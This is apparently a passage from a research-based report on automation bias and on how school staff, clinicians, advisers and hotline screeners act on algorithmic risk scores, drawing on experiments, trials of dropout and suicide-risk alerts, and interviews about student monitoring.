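The mammography figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they exaggerate the harm done by the wrong ones. Some of the drop is the loss of the help that a right suggestion gives to a reader who would have failed alone. Weak comparisons are common in this research. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. They linked automation bias to mental workload and to how hard the advice is to check. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* adds time pressure and trust in the system. A counsellor who opens an alert between two appointments faces several of these conditions, because she has little time and usually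 has to find the student to check the alert.

### An experiment with teachers

None of these experiments involved school counsellors or school psychologists, and there may be no controlled trial that gives them students' risk scores. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns psychologists about automation bias, but the trial it cites tested physicians who received wrong advice from a language model.

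Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same course paper, which came with a fictitious report on whether AI had written it. The report put the paper's AI content at either 7 or 87 per cent. Half of the reports at each level also marked four formulaic sentences in red, with wording that invited a manual review.

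| AI content in the report | Sentences in red | Average mark out of 100 | Logical structure (1–7) | Readiness to intervene (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | No | 73.3 | 4.49 | 3.40 |
| 7% | Yes | 71.9 | 4.37 | 3.72 |
| 87% | No | 60.6 | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| 87% | Yes | 51.6 | 2.89 | 5.66 |

"Readiness to intervene" combines asking for a revision, reminding the student of the rules and asking how they wrote the paper. A teacher who sees a score of 87 per cent and asks the student about the paper may be acting reasonably. The ratings of logical structure are harder to defend, because the argument was identical in every condition. The score changed how teachers read the paper, and the red sentences made the effect stronger when the score was high. A content alert with a severity label and a highlighted phrase looks much the same, and could lead a counsellor to read ordinary gloom in the rest of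 a student's writing as a sign of danger.

The size of the effect may not generalize, because Du and colleagues used one paper and two extreme scores, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detection tool. Every group received a report, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the high score lowering marks and how much from the low score raising them. If the low score reassured teachers, that also matters for schools, because a reassuring score can lead to omission errors.

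### Using the same score differently by race

People may also give the same score more weight for some groups than for others. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Each worker judged 25 defendants from short profiles that included race, and about half also saw a risk score. The same 500 defendants appeared in both groups, which allowed the researchers to calculate

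influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c),

where r is the score, and t and c are the average estimates by people who saw it and people who did not. If the group without the score estimates 30 per cent, the score is 50 per cent and the group that sees it settles on 42 per cent, its influence is 0.6. A value of 1 means that people simply adopted the score.

The average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, it had about the same influence for black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a relative difference of 25.9 per cent. The score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a practical difference of only about 1.2 points. This gap fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers averaged by defendant, but was significant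 when they counted every prediction separately.

Part of the difference came from double counting. High scores had more influence when a defendant had many prior convictions, which were already factored into the score. An assistant principal can make the same mistake if he sees a high dropout score based partly on discipline records and then treats the student's suspensions as further evidence of risk. This error will mostly affect students from groups that schools suspend more often.

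The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not send anyone to jail. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that participants in such studies only make predictions, whereas professionals make decisions. The experiment shows that the same score can affect two people differently, but not how large that effect would be among trained staff.

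### Discounting a score after seeing it fail

Other research finds the opposite problem, known as *algorithm aversion*. People often prefer their own or another person's judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate, and they forgive its mistakes less readily than human ones. Green and Chen cite both algorithm aversion and automation bias in *Disparate Interactions*, and their results show signs of both. Participants who saw the score predicted better than those who did not. But they departed from it in 59 per cent of cases and on average did worse than the score alone, so by that measure they relied on it too little.

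Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same person. The students in Skitka's experiment thought the aid was less reliable than it was, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. People's opinion of a system is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. Counsellors who say in a survey that they distrust alerts may therefore still show automation bias.

An override does not prove aversion either. After Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in 2011, the tool recommended release without money bail for 90 per cent of defendants, but the rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, before falling back. The threshold formula allows for two explanations. The judges may have distrusted the tool, or they may have accepted its estimates but thought a crime by a released defendant so serious that even a small risk justified detention or money bail.

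In a school, repeated false alarms can make it reasonable to discount a system's alerts. A counsellor who has opened forty alerts, none of which concerned a student in danger, has some reason to expect the next similar alert to be false too. But she would be wrong to assume the same about a different kind of alert, such as a student's typed account of a plan.

### A randomised trial of suicide-risk alerts

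In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the form of an alert affects what professionals do. They ran the trial from August 2022 to February 2023 in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where staff did not routinely screen every patient for suicide risk. As each patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medications, earlier visits and demographic data to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days.

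The model estimated the chance at 2 per cent or more in 596 of 7,732 visits, involving 561 patients with an average age of 59. The software randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. In 289 visits, a window interrupted the clinician's work and an icon appeared in the patient's record. In the other 307, the record showed only the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same window. With either alert, clinicians could choose to assess the patient with the Columbia scale or another method.

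| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Record shows an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the odds of choosing to assess were 17.7 times higher with the interruptive alert. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6.4 to 48.8, so the alert increased the odds, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Records are a stricter measure than clicks, and clinicians who chose to assess after an interruption recorded an assessment only about half the time. Some may have asked the patient without writing anything down, while others may have clicked just to close the window.

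The trial had no group without alerts, so the researchers searched the notes of similar patients from the same months a year earlier and found assessments in 64 of 832 visits, or 8 per cent. The rate was nearly three times as high with interruptive alerts, although something else may have changed between the two years. With passive alerts, it was half the earlier rate. Because the trial randomised visits, a clinician could receive both types of alert, and one who was used to pop-ups might have taken their absence as reassurance. That would be an omission error caused by the alert system, but the trial did not test this explanation.

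The trial also could not show whether the alerts helped anyone. Walsh and colleagues had not designed it to detect a change in suicide attempts, and the records show no suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group during the following 30 days. If the average predicted risk of about 3.4 per cent was accurate, around 19 of the 561 patients would have been expected to attempt suicide in that time. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the absence of any recorded attempts suggests that the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) had found that the model's performance varied between clinical settings and that it would need recalibrating for new ones.

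The 42 per cent also does not measure automation bias. Nobody knew which alerts were wrong, so nobody could count how many wrong ones clinicians followed. Asking about suicidal thoughts also takes little effort, so the threshold formula can justify it even when the risk is very low. The trial was not a serious test of alert fatigue either, because its 71 clinicians received 289 interruptions in six months, or about four each. By comparison, Brittani Phillips in Florida had counted 19 severe alerts by February of one school year.

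The difference between the two alerts still matters to schools because many of their products offer the same choice between a dashboard and an email, text or call. A district that leaves moderate alerts on a dashboard should expect staff to overlook most of them. That may be a sensible way to save attention for severe alerts, but the district should not count the students with moderate alerts as monitored. Schools would learn more about benefit from a larger trial. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes one that will compare a suicide-risk model with usual care in three large health systems.

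### Tested remedies

In a second experiment in her report to NASA, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. Another group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction.

Only teaching students about the errors significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Students who had been taught followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those who only knew they could check. The difference is about a third, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Those who were ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The "Verify" prompt and the second person made no significant difference either,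 and none of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

Requiring two staff members to read each alert may not protect against a wrong one if both start from the system's label. But two students at one screen are a poor model of a principal and a psychologist who know different things about a child. A second reader is most likely to help when they have information the first lacks.

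*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, reports that automation bias fell in another flight simulation when people were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In schools, the effect would depend on what staff are held accountable for. A counsellor whose superiors review only missed cases has a reason to follow every flag, accurate or not.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared other ways of presenting a score. They recruited 1,156 people to make bail predictions and 732 to make loan predictions, and gave each person 40 cases. One group saw only the case, and a second also saw the score. A third found the score already filled in as their answer, a fourth read which facts had raised or lowered the score, and a fifth learned the true outcome after each prediction. The sixth group made their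 own estimate first, then saw the score and could revise.

Participants in both settings predicted most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. They also did better with an explanation or a filled-in answer than with no score, but the plain score improved accuracy too, so this does not show that explanations add anything. Immediate feedback did not reliably help, perhaps because it is hard to tell from one outcome whether an estimate of 30 per cent was sound. Participants could not judge the score's accuracy or adjust their reliance to it in any version, and racial bias remained in all of them.

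The "Verify" prompt and the prior estimate were both meant to force people to reflect, but only the prior estimate did well. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but the reason may be that people who have already committed to an estimate can compare the score with it, while people prompted to verify have to doubt an answer that is already in front of them.

A later paper, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, reports that efforts to counter the bias, including training and prompts to verify, have had little success. Some people look at the information that would expose an error and still fail to take it in. The paper also warns that highly accurate software tends to increase the bias, making users even less able to notice when the software fails. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance", arguing that errors of omission with alerting systems have several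 causes and that training or new procedures will not address them all.

### A counsellor who knows the student

In the bail experiments, participants saw the same facts as the algorithm, plus race and gender. They had no useful extra information, so unsurprisingly they did worse than the score. A school counsellor may have information the software doesn't have, such as that a student's father left last week or that the student's favourite band writes songs about death. The finding that people should usually defer to the score therefore does not apply to her.

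Evidence from college advising suggests that such knowledge can matter. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where 520 students had specially trained advisers with access to an academic risk predictor and 517 had standard advising. After six years, the graduation rate was 7 per cent higher in the first group. The trial found no significant benefits at the ten other institutions where it ran.

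Schechtman and colleagues asked whether the advisers used information that an algorithm would not have. They tested whether, among students who appeared similar in the university's data, those who received a particular intervention later had different grades or a different chance of staying enrolled. They found such differences for five kinds of intervention, and estimate that two out of three interventions were plausibly targeted using information missing from the data. Advisers' notes on money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances are consistent with this. But the test cannot prove that advisers used such information, because the interventions themselves could have changed the outcomes. The old risk scores were also unavailable, so the study does not show how often advisers overrode a score or whether they were right to.

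Knowing a student can also mislead a counsellor. One who remembers years of trouble may count that history twice when the score already includes it, and one who likes the student may dismiss a correct alert. Child-protection staff have received wrong scores in real cases, and how they responded is a more direct test of professional judgment than a simulation.

The warning about omission errors applies most clearly to the counsellor, because knowing some students well does not help her notice the ones she has never met. Skitka compared those errors with an unaided group's, and none of the remedies she tried reduced them. A wrong flag is easier to correct, provided the counsellor talks to the student before anyone calls the police.

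Schools could also ask staff to record their own judgement before they see the score, the remedy that did best in Green and Chen's second experiment. This is simple with dropout scores, because a counsellor can list the students she is worried about before she opens the dashboard. It is harder with content alerts, because the alert is often how she learns that anything has happened. The software could first show her the student's words and their context, then reveal the severity label after she has recorded her view. This extra step would have to take only seconds in an emergency. No experiment has yet tested it with school staff.

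## Field studies: what staff did with scores in real services

Most laboratory findings on automation bias come from people whose choices affected nobody. In Wisconsin's schools, at Georgia State University and on a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, staff used scores on real cases for years, and researchers later examined the records. To tell whether staff deferred to a score, a researcher needs to know the score, what the staff member did and what happened afterwards. Wisconsin never systematically recorded what staff did, and the researchers who studied Georgia State could not obtain the old scores. Of the three, only the hotline has records of both the scores and the decisions.

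### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system gave each student a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that the student would graduate within four years of starting high school, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. Unlike with most risk scores, a lower number meant higher risk. A student who needed a fifth year counted as not graduating, just like one who dropped out.

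The software calculated each student's score from the previous year's attendance, suspensions, expulsions, school changes and state test results, and from the student's school and demographic attributes. These attributes included income and race, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Twice a year, schools received a list of their students, each labeled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk.

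A student was labeled high risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) report in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that the margin was about three points for nearly all students. They followed about 215,000 eighth-graders, in four cohorts, until graduation.

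| Label | Score, with a margin of three | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below 75.5 | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The high-risk label was correct about three times in ten. The figures in the table imply that only a third to a half of the students who failed to graduate on time had carried that label in eighth grade, so a counsellor who looked only at the red names would have missed at least half of them.

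The number could mislead staff more than the label. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60 per cent of similar students in the past had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated students' chances. Around 80 per cent of white students with a score of about 35 graduated on time, but a counsellor who took the department's explanation literally would have expected only about 35 per cent to do so.

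The scores still ranked students in roughly the right order, which matters more if a school starts with the lowest scores. But the ranking was unfair between groups. Non-white students with an 80 per cent graduation rate scored about 60, higher than white students with the same rate, so a school working up from the bottom of the list would have reached the white students first.

In *False Alarm* (2023), the main article on the system from the technology news organisation The Markup, Todd Feathers reported that the software was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. That is close to the rate in the table. He also reported that the state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

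This finding is compatible with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that the scores were more accurate for non-white students if "false alarm rate" means the share of eventual graduates whom the system had flagged. More Black students had low scores, so more of those who went on to graduate had received a red label. If the term means the share of flags that were wrong, the two findings are hard to reconcile. On the first reading, Black students were disadvantaged in two ways: many who were going to graduate received a label they did not need, and those who did need help had lower priority for it than white students with the same chance of graduating.

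### Students just above and just below the line

Did a high-risk label lead to help that kept students in school? Comparing all high-risk students with everyone else cannot answer this, because the high-risk students were less likely to graduate to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people on either side of a cut-off. A student with a score of 75.4 and one with 75.6 are practically the same, but the first has a high-risk label and the second a moderate one. If students just below the line graduate more often than those just above it, the label and whatever staff did about it are the likely reason. In symbols, the researchers estimated

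label effect = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | score + margin = 78.5],

where E is an average and Y is 1 if the student graduates on time with that label and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe the same student with both labels, so the researchers took the 1,888 students within one point of the line and fitted a separate straight line to the graduation rates on each side. The gap between the two lines at the cut-off is the estimate. They included only districts that logged on to the state's website at least once a year.

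The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1). Neither result is statistically significant.

The comparison could easily have missed a worthwhile effect of the labels, because there were so few students near the line that only an effect of almost seven points would have counted as significant. A gain of five points would fall short of that but would still be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

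The estimate also measures only the effect of the label, not of the whole system. Staff could see the score as well as the colour, and the department allowed schools to set their own thresholds. A counsellor who worked through the list from the lowest score would have treated students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike. Even if her help enabled both to graduate, the comparison at the cut-off would show no effect.

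### Why a label might change nothing

The effect of a label on graduation can be broken down roughly as

label effect = (share of students who get help because of the label) × (gain in graduation from that help).

If a label brings extra help to 20 per cent of labelled students, and that help raises their chance of graduating by ten percentage points, the label raises the group's graduation rate by only two points. The effect is zero if staff ignore the label, if they take it seriously but have no tutoring or counselling hours to offer, or if every labelled student gets help that does not work. Graduation rates look the same in all three cases, but the first calls for changing how staff use scores, the second for more money and the third for better help.

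Around two-thirds of Wisconsin districts logged on to the score system at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, and use was higher in districts with low graduation rates. These data rule out only the simplest explanation, that nobody looked at the scores, because the logs record which district logged on but not which person. One administrator could download every score in a single visit, and the logs would not show whether a counsellor ever saw them.

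The department's guidance recommended that schools act immediately for high-risk students, then look at those at moderate risk. It required neither step and let schools choose what help to give. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools lacked prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores, and that there was no systematic data on what they did in response. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked guidance and resources, but they say finding out would take a closer study of educators at work.

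*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a prediction cannot improve a student's results without an action such as tutoring or financial support. If Wisconsin had recorded those actions, the same comparison could have distinguished between the explanations. If students just below the cut-off had received more tutoring but were no more likely to graduate, that would suggest the tutoring was ineffective. If they had received no extra tutoring, that would mean staff had ignored the label or had nothing to offer. Without those records, nobody can say how often Wisconsin's counsellors followed or overrode a score.

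### Whether schools needed individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed to score individual students. They trained one model on everything in the data about each eighth-grader and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, budgets and local incomes. For each model, they took the 11 per cent of students ranked most at risk, the same share that received a high-risk label. Of the students picked by the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those picked by the school and district model.

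The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group, because neither group is close to certain to graduate.

This holds only if help works equally well for everyone. If it instead got one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, the graduation rate would rise by about 4.9 points in the full model's group and by 4 points in the other. Using individual scores would then produce about a fifth more graduates for the same money. But help could also work better for the students picked by school and district, who had better attendance and test scores, because a little help might be enough for more of them. The case against individual scores is plausible but unproven without evidence on which students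 respond to help.

A prediction based on schools and districts is more useful to a state than to a counsellor. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, and the state could pay for smaller classes there without individual scores. But such a prediction gives every student in a school the same score, so it cannot help a counsellor decide whom to see first. It also misses struggling students in good schools. In the test data, a tenth of students were outside the group picked by school and district but had a less than 90 per cent chance of graduating according to the full model.

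The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction later paused this system and a related one for college and career readiness, from 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, it said it was doing so to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. In August 2026, the department was still telling districts on its website that the data were unavailable, that it was evaluating the systems' future, and that districts should use local data in the meantime.

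### Trials that randomised schools and counsellors

Unlike the Wisconsin comparison, a randomised trial of a whole system captures everything staff do with the data, not only their response to a label. Faria and colleagues (2017) ran the largest such trial in American schools, with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. They assigned about half of the schools to adopt an early warning system.

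Staff in these schools were supposed to follow a procedure called EWIMS. The *Michigan EWIMS Implementation Guide* lists seven steps: establish who is responsible, use a data tool, review the data, interpret it, assign and provide help, monitor the students, and refine the process. Students get help only in the fifth step, so a team can spend months on meetings and spreadsheets before any ninth-grader notices a difference.

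Perdomo and colleagues write in their summary of the trial that, after a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grade averages. The trial's own report is a little more favourable, with chronic absence at 10 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the other schools, and 21 per cent of students failing a course, compared with 26 per cent. The schools struggled considerably to put the procedure into practice, so these results may reflect the effects of a partly adopted system more than those of one that staff use fully. A year is also too short to show an effect on graduation. Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) reached similar conclusions from a two-year trial in 41 schools.

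Plak and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing what counsellors do with a score by randomising whether student counsellors at a large Dutch university received information about which first-year students were at risk. Counselling with this information did not reduce dropout or increase the credits students earned. As in Wisconsin, the outcomes alone do not show whether counsellors ignored the information or acted on it without success.

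### The advising trial at Georgia State

The most encouraging result comes from the advising trial at Georgia State University, where the program included much more than a list of flagged students. Each specially trained adviser was responsible for about 150 students, compared with the university's usual caseload of 300, which it had earlier reduced from 700. The advisers regularly reviewed each student's degree plan and contacted students when an early alert or a review suggested a problem.

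Schechtman and colleagues report that after four years, treated students had grade averages 0.16 points higher than the control group's and had earned about six more credits. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) compared graduation after six years, leaving out students who had proved ineligible or had left the study. Of the remaining students, 68 per cent of the 488 in the treated group had graduated, compared with 61 per cent of the 476 in the control group.

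Almost all of the gain was among Black students. Seventy per cent of Black students in the treatment group graduated, compared with 55 per cent in the control group. For other students, the figures were 69 and 68 per cent. The alert models did not use race. As a partial explanation, Rossman and colleagues note that advisers recorded an average of 47 interventions for each Black student over four years and 42 for each of the others. That difference of about a tenth seems too small to explain most of the gap between the two groups' gains.

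Georgia State was the only one of the 11 universities with a significant gain, and across all 11 the graduation rate was 70 per cent in both groups. At the University of California, Riverside, treated students were five percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled. Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each university and treated a p-value below 0.10 as significant. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results in 22 tests, on average. Two results were significant, the graduation gain at Georgia State and the loss at Riverside.

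The gain is still more credible than this count suggests. Its p-value was 0.018, and students at Georgia State already had better grades after four years. Georgia State also continued the programme for all six years, while the other universities stopped after three.

In interviews and site visits, the evaluators found problems with the programme at other universities. Some alert systems sent nothing to advisers, who had to search the data for students in trouble. Advisers who did not search were often unable to offer timely help. Clinicians at Vanderbilt responded to passive alerts in much the same way. Other universities had several alert systems, which advisers had to combine by hand. At eight universities, students kept a departmental adviser as well as the new one, and many preferred the adviser they already had. Six universities lost advisers or other staff within two years, so caseloads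 rose well above 150.

At four universities, between a third and a half of the treated students had not met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year, so an alert could do little for them. Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, but they had better alert tools and support services, and each student had only one adviser. The trial tested the whole programme together, so nobody knows how much the risk scores contributed to the gain, or whether a school that bought the software without the advisers would see any gain.

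### What the advisers' logs can reveal

Schechtman and colleagues searched the logs from the first four years for signs that advisers at Georgia State did more than follow alerts. Advisers had recorded each meeting and ticked what they did from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or referring the student to an instructor. After removing students with missing data, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

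They call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chooses it because of something the algorithm cannot see, and that hidden fact makes the action more useful for this student than it would otherwise be. For example, one adviser learned that a student's health condition made walking difficult and recommended classes held close together. The same timetable would be of little use to a student who could walk across campus.

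The logs cannot show directly whether an action met these conditions, so the researchers tested a weaker one. They started from the assumption that

A ⊥ Y | X,

which means that, among students with the same data X, an adviser's action A is unrelated to the later outcome Y. If this is true, it should make no difference which of two matching students received the action.

The test therefore pairs students with nearly identical data. For each pair, a computer has a 50% chance of swapping the records of what the advisers did. It repeats this shuffle many times and checks how closely actions and outcomes correspond in each shuffled log. If they correspond more closely in the real log than in nearly all the shuffled ones, the advisers' actions are linked to outcomes in a way the data do not explain. The researchers also tested for actions linked to worse outcomes, because a good adviser will spend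 more time on students in trouble.

Five interventions passed. Developing a degree plan was associated with higher grades that term, and recommending a schedule with returning the next term. Asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress towards a degree were all associated with lower grades. Advisers used these five in 5,615 of 8,385 recorded interventions (67 per cent), hence the estimate that two in three were plausibly expertly targeted. That estimate includes routine uses of the five, and recommending a schedule was a default action for most students.

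A link between an action and an outcome can also have several explanations. Students may have done badly after a warning about their progress because it discouraged them, or because advisers had correctly noticed who was in difficulty. Students who received a schedule may have returned because of it, or because those who plan to return tend to ask for one. Schechtman and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. They construct two models of advising, one with expert targeting and one without, that produce exactly the same pattern of actions and outcomes, so a researcher who sees only that pattern cannot tell which model is true.

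Some of the advisers' written comments record judgments that the software had no means of making. They describe a student without a permanent home, another who was at college mainly because of a father's pressure, and a third whom the adviser persuaded to take mathematics to stay on track, although the student wanted a break from it. But 109 of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking a student to make an appointment concerned low engagement, mostly students who had missed an appointment or never made one, which a computer could easily track.

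The choice of data for the matching raises a more serious doubt. Schechtman and colleagues matched students on information from when they enrolled, such as high school grades and entrance test scores, but not on grades from later terms, because the test could not handle information that kept changing. Suppose two students enrol with identical records and one fails a course in the second year. The software alerts the adviser, who follows its suggestion and asks the student to make an appointment. The enrolment data cannot explain the link between this action and lower grades, so the action counts towards passing the test, and deference to the software could look like expertise.

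Without the old risk scores, the researchers could not separate the two. The study suggests that advisers often knew things about their students that were missing from the university's records, and sometimes acted on that knowledge.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault let researchers study professionals who were shown wrong scores while making real decisions. The advising trial had no such cases. Since August 2016, staff on the county's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports a concern, the software searches county records about the family and displays a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance of later events such as the county removing a child from home within two years. The call screener then decides whether to "screen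 in" the report for investigation by the county or screen it out. For the highest scores, investigation was the default, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report.

For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the ones the software should have produced. They found that the tool affected screeners' decisions, which changed after the county introduced it. But screeners were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

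This result contrasts with the flight simulator and mammography experiments, in which many people followed wrong advice. The screeners may not have recognised the fault, however. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the software did not use, and could look at the family's history themselves. A screener who heard a frightening account would probably have sent an investigator whether the score was 6 or 16. This can protect a family from some software errors, but only when the screener has good information from another source. Because the fault was an accident rather than an experiment, the families with wrong scores may also have differed from others in ways that affected the decision.

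Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions and interviewed the screeners. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, they estimate that the algorithm alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. The gap was 9 points when screeners made the decisions. Screeners disagreed with the algorithm about a third of the time, according to a 2022 Associated Press report on the research. The screeners told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and made allowances for factors the tool could not take into account.

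County officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical, because the tool had never made decisions alone. The 20-point figure does depend on assumptions about how an automatic system would have worked. A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were better. The gap would also narrow if screeners wrongly left some Black children in danger, and Cheng and colleagues' findings on accuracy were less clear than their findings on the gap. Accuracy is hard to judge here because the county's own staff influence whether a child is later removed from home. An investigation can lead to a removal that nobody would have considered if the screener had closed the case.

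Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Devil is in the Details* that the design of the tool itself contains policy choices presented as technical ones. They object, for example, to its use of records from the criminal justice and behavioural health systems, which can keep a family's score high long after the family's circumstances have changed. On this view, screeners who override the score correct some of the harm in individual cases, but the county remains responsible for a score that needs so much correction.

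Overrides do not always favour the disadvantaged group. Schechtman and colleagues contrast the hotline, where discretion reduced a disparity, with courts in Kentucky, where judges added to one by overriding low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A school that lets staff overrule its software would have to check its own records by group to know which effect overrides have there.

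The hotline also differs from a school in ways that probably make overrides easier. Screeners' whole job is screening calls. They talk to the person who raised the concern and decide only whether to investigate. A school counsellor handles alerts alongside other work, may have only a typed sentence to go on, and must choose among several responses. She may know the student well, which a screener almost never does, but she cannot easily use that knowledge if the alert arrives at night.

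Every hotline case begins with someone worried about a child, so the Allegheny studies could only show what staff do with scores for children someone has already noticed. They do not show whether a counsellor with a monitoring system still looks for students nobody is worried about and the system has not flagged.

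## Interviews and surveys: how school staff describe the work

Researchers have not had records of school alerts comparable to those of the Allegheny hotline, so much of the evidence on how staff handle alerts comes from interviews and surveys. Staff can give reasons that logs don't record, such as why a counsellor phoned a mother before phoning the police, but they are much less able to say how much the software influenced them.

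### RAND's interview study

RAND released its study of suicide-risk monitoring in December 2023, and the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, followed in 2024. The researchers spoke to dozens of people, including school staff, parents, health professionals, company representatives and members of advocacy groups. They call the study preliminary.

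*Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024), a Time essay by three of the researchers, reports that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available to review them. Schools see this as the surest way to get help to a student quickly. The researchers warn that police may be badly placed to help and that an encounter could turn violent, especially for young people of colour.

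Automatic forwarding also means that nobody at the school checks whether the evidence justifies a police visit, so a song lyric can prompt one as easily as a goodbye note. A rota of on-call counsellors would avoid this, if a district could pay for one. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* also describes districts that rely on their relationships with local police to check on students after hours.

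Staff valued the alerts mainly for bringing students to their attention. One superintendent told the researchers that the software can identify students whom the school has not yet noticed. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, school staff and health care providers described cases in which a tool had identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have detected. These accounts are good evidence that alerts sometimes lead staff to a student in danger, but weaker evidence that the student would otherwise have gone unnoticed, because a friend might have told a teacher. Successes are also over-represented in interviews, since a counsellor cannot report a case that neither she nor the software noticed.

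The interviews suggested that monitoring also reassures staff and caregivers. This reassurance helps only if they keep looking for at-risk students who type nothing alarming.

RAND wrote that its interviews suggest the tools can help to identify students at risk. District Administration, a magazine for school leaders, made a stronger claim, reporting that almost everyone agrees the tools can "effectively identify" these students. The difference matters because some interviewees worked for companies that sell such tools, and RAND also concluded that data are needed on whether the tools improve students' mental health.

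Some accounts describe harm to students. A teacher described a student with a mental health problem whom the school suspended instead of sending to a counsellor. In RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Paige describes LGBTQ students who had to explain their searches to school administrators, and so revealed their sexuality or gender identity to adults they had not chosen to tell. Interviews like these are evidence that such harm occurs, but they don't measure how often.

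RAND recommends that districts:

- consult parents, health care providers and others on how staff should act on alerts and whom they should inform
- tell families what the software tracks, what triggers an alert, who can see the data and how to opt out
- set up a consistent response that coordinates IT staff, safety staff, counsellors and school leaders, within a crisis plan that limits reliance on police
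- track what follows each alert, including police involvement, discipline and false positives
- use the introduction of monitoring as an occasion to teach students about mental health and the help available
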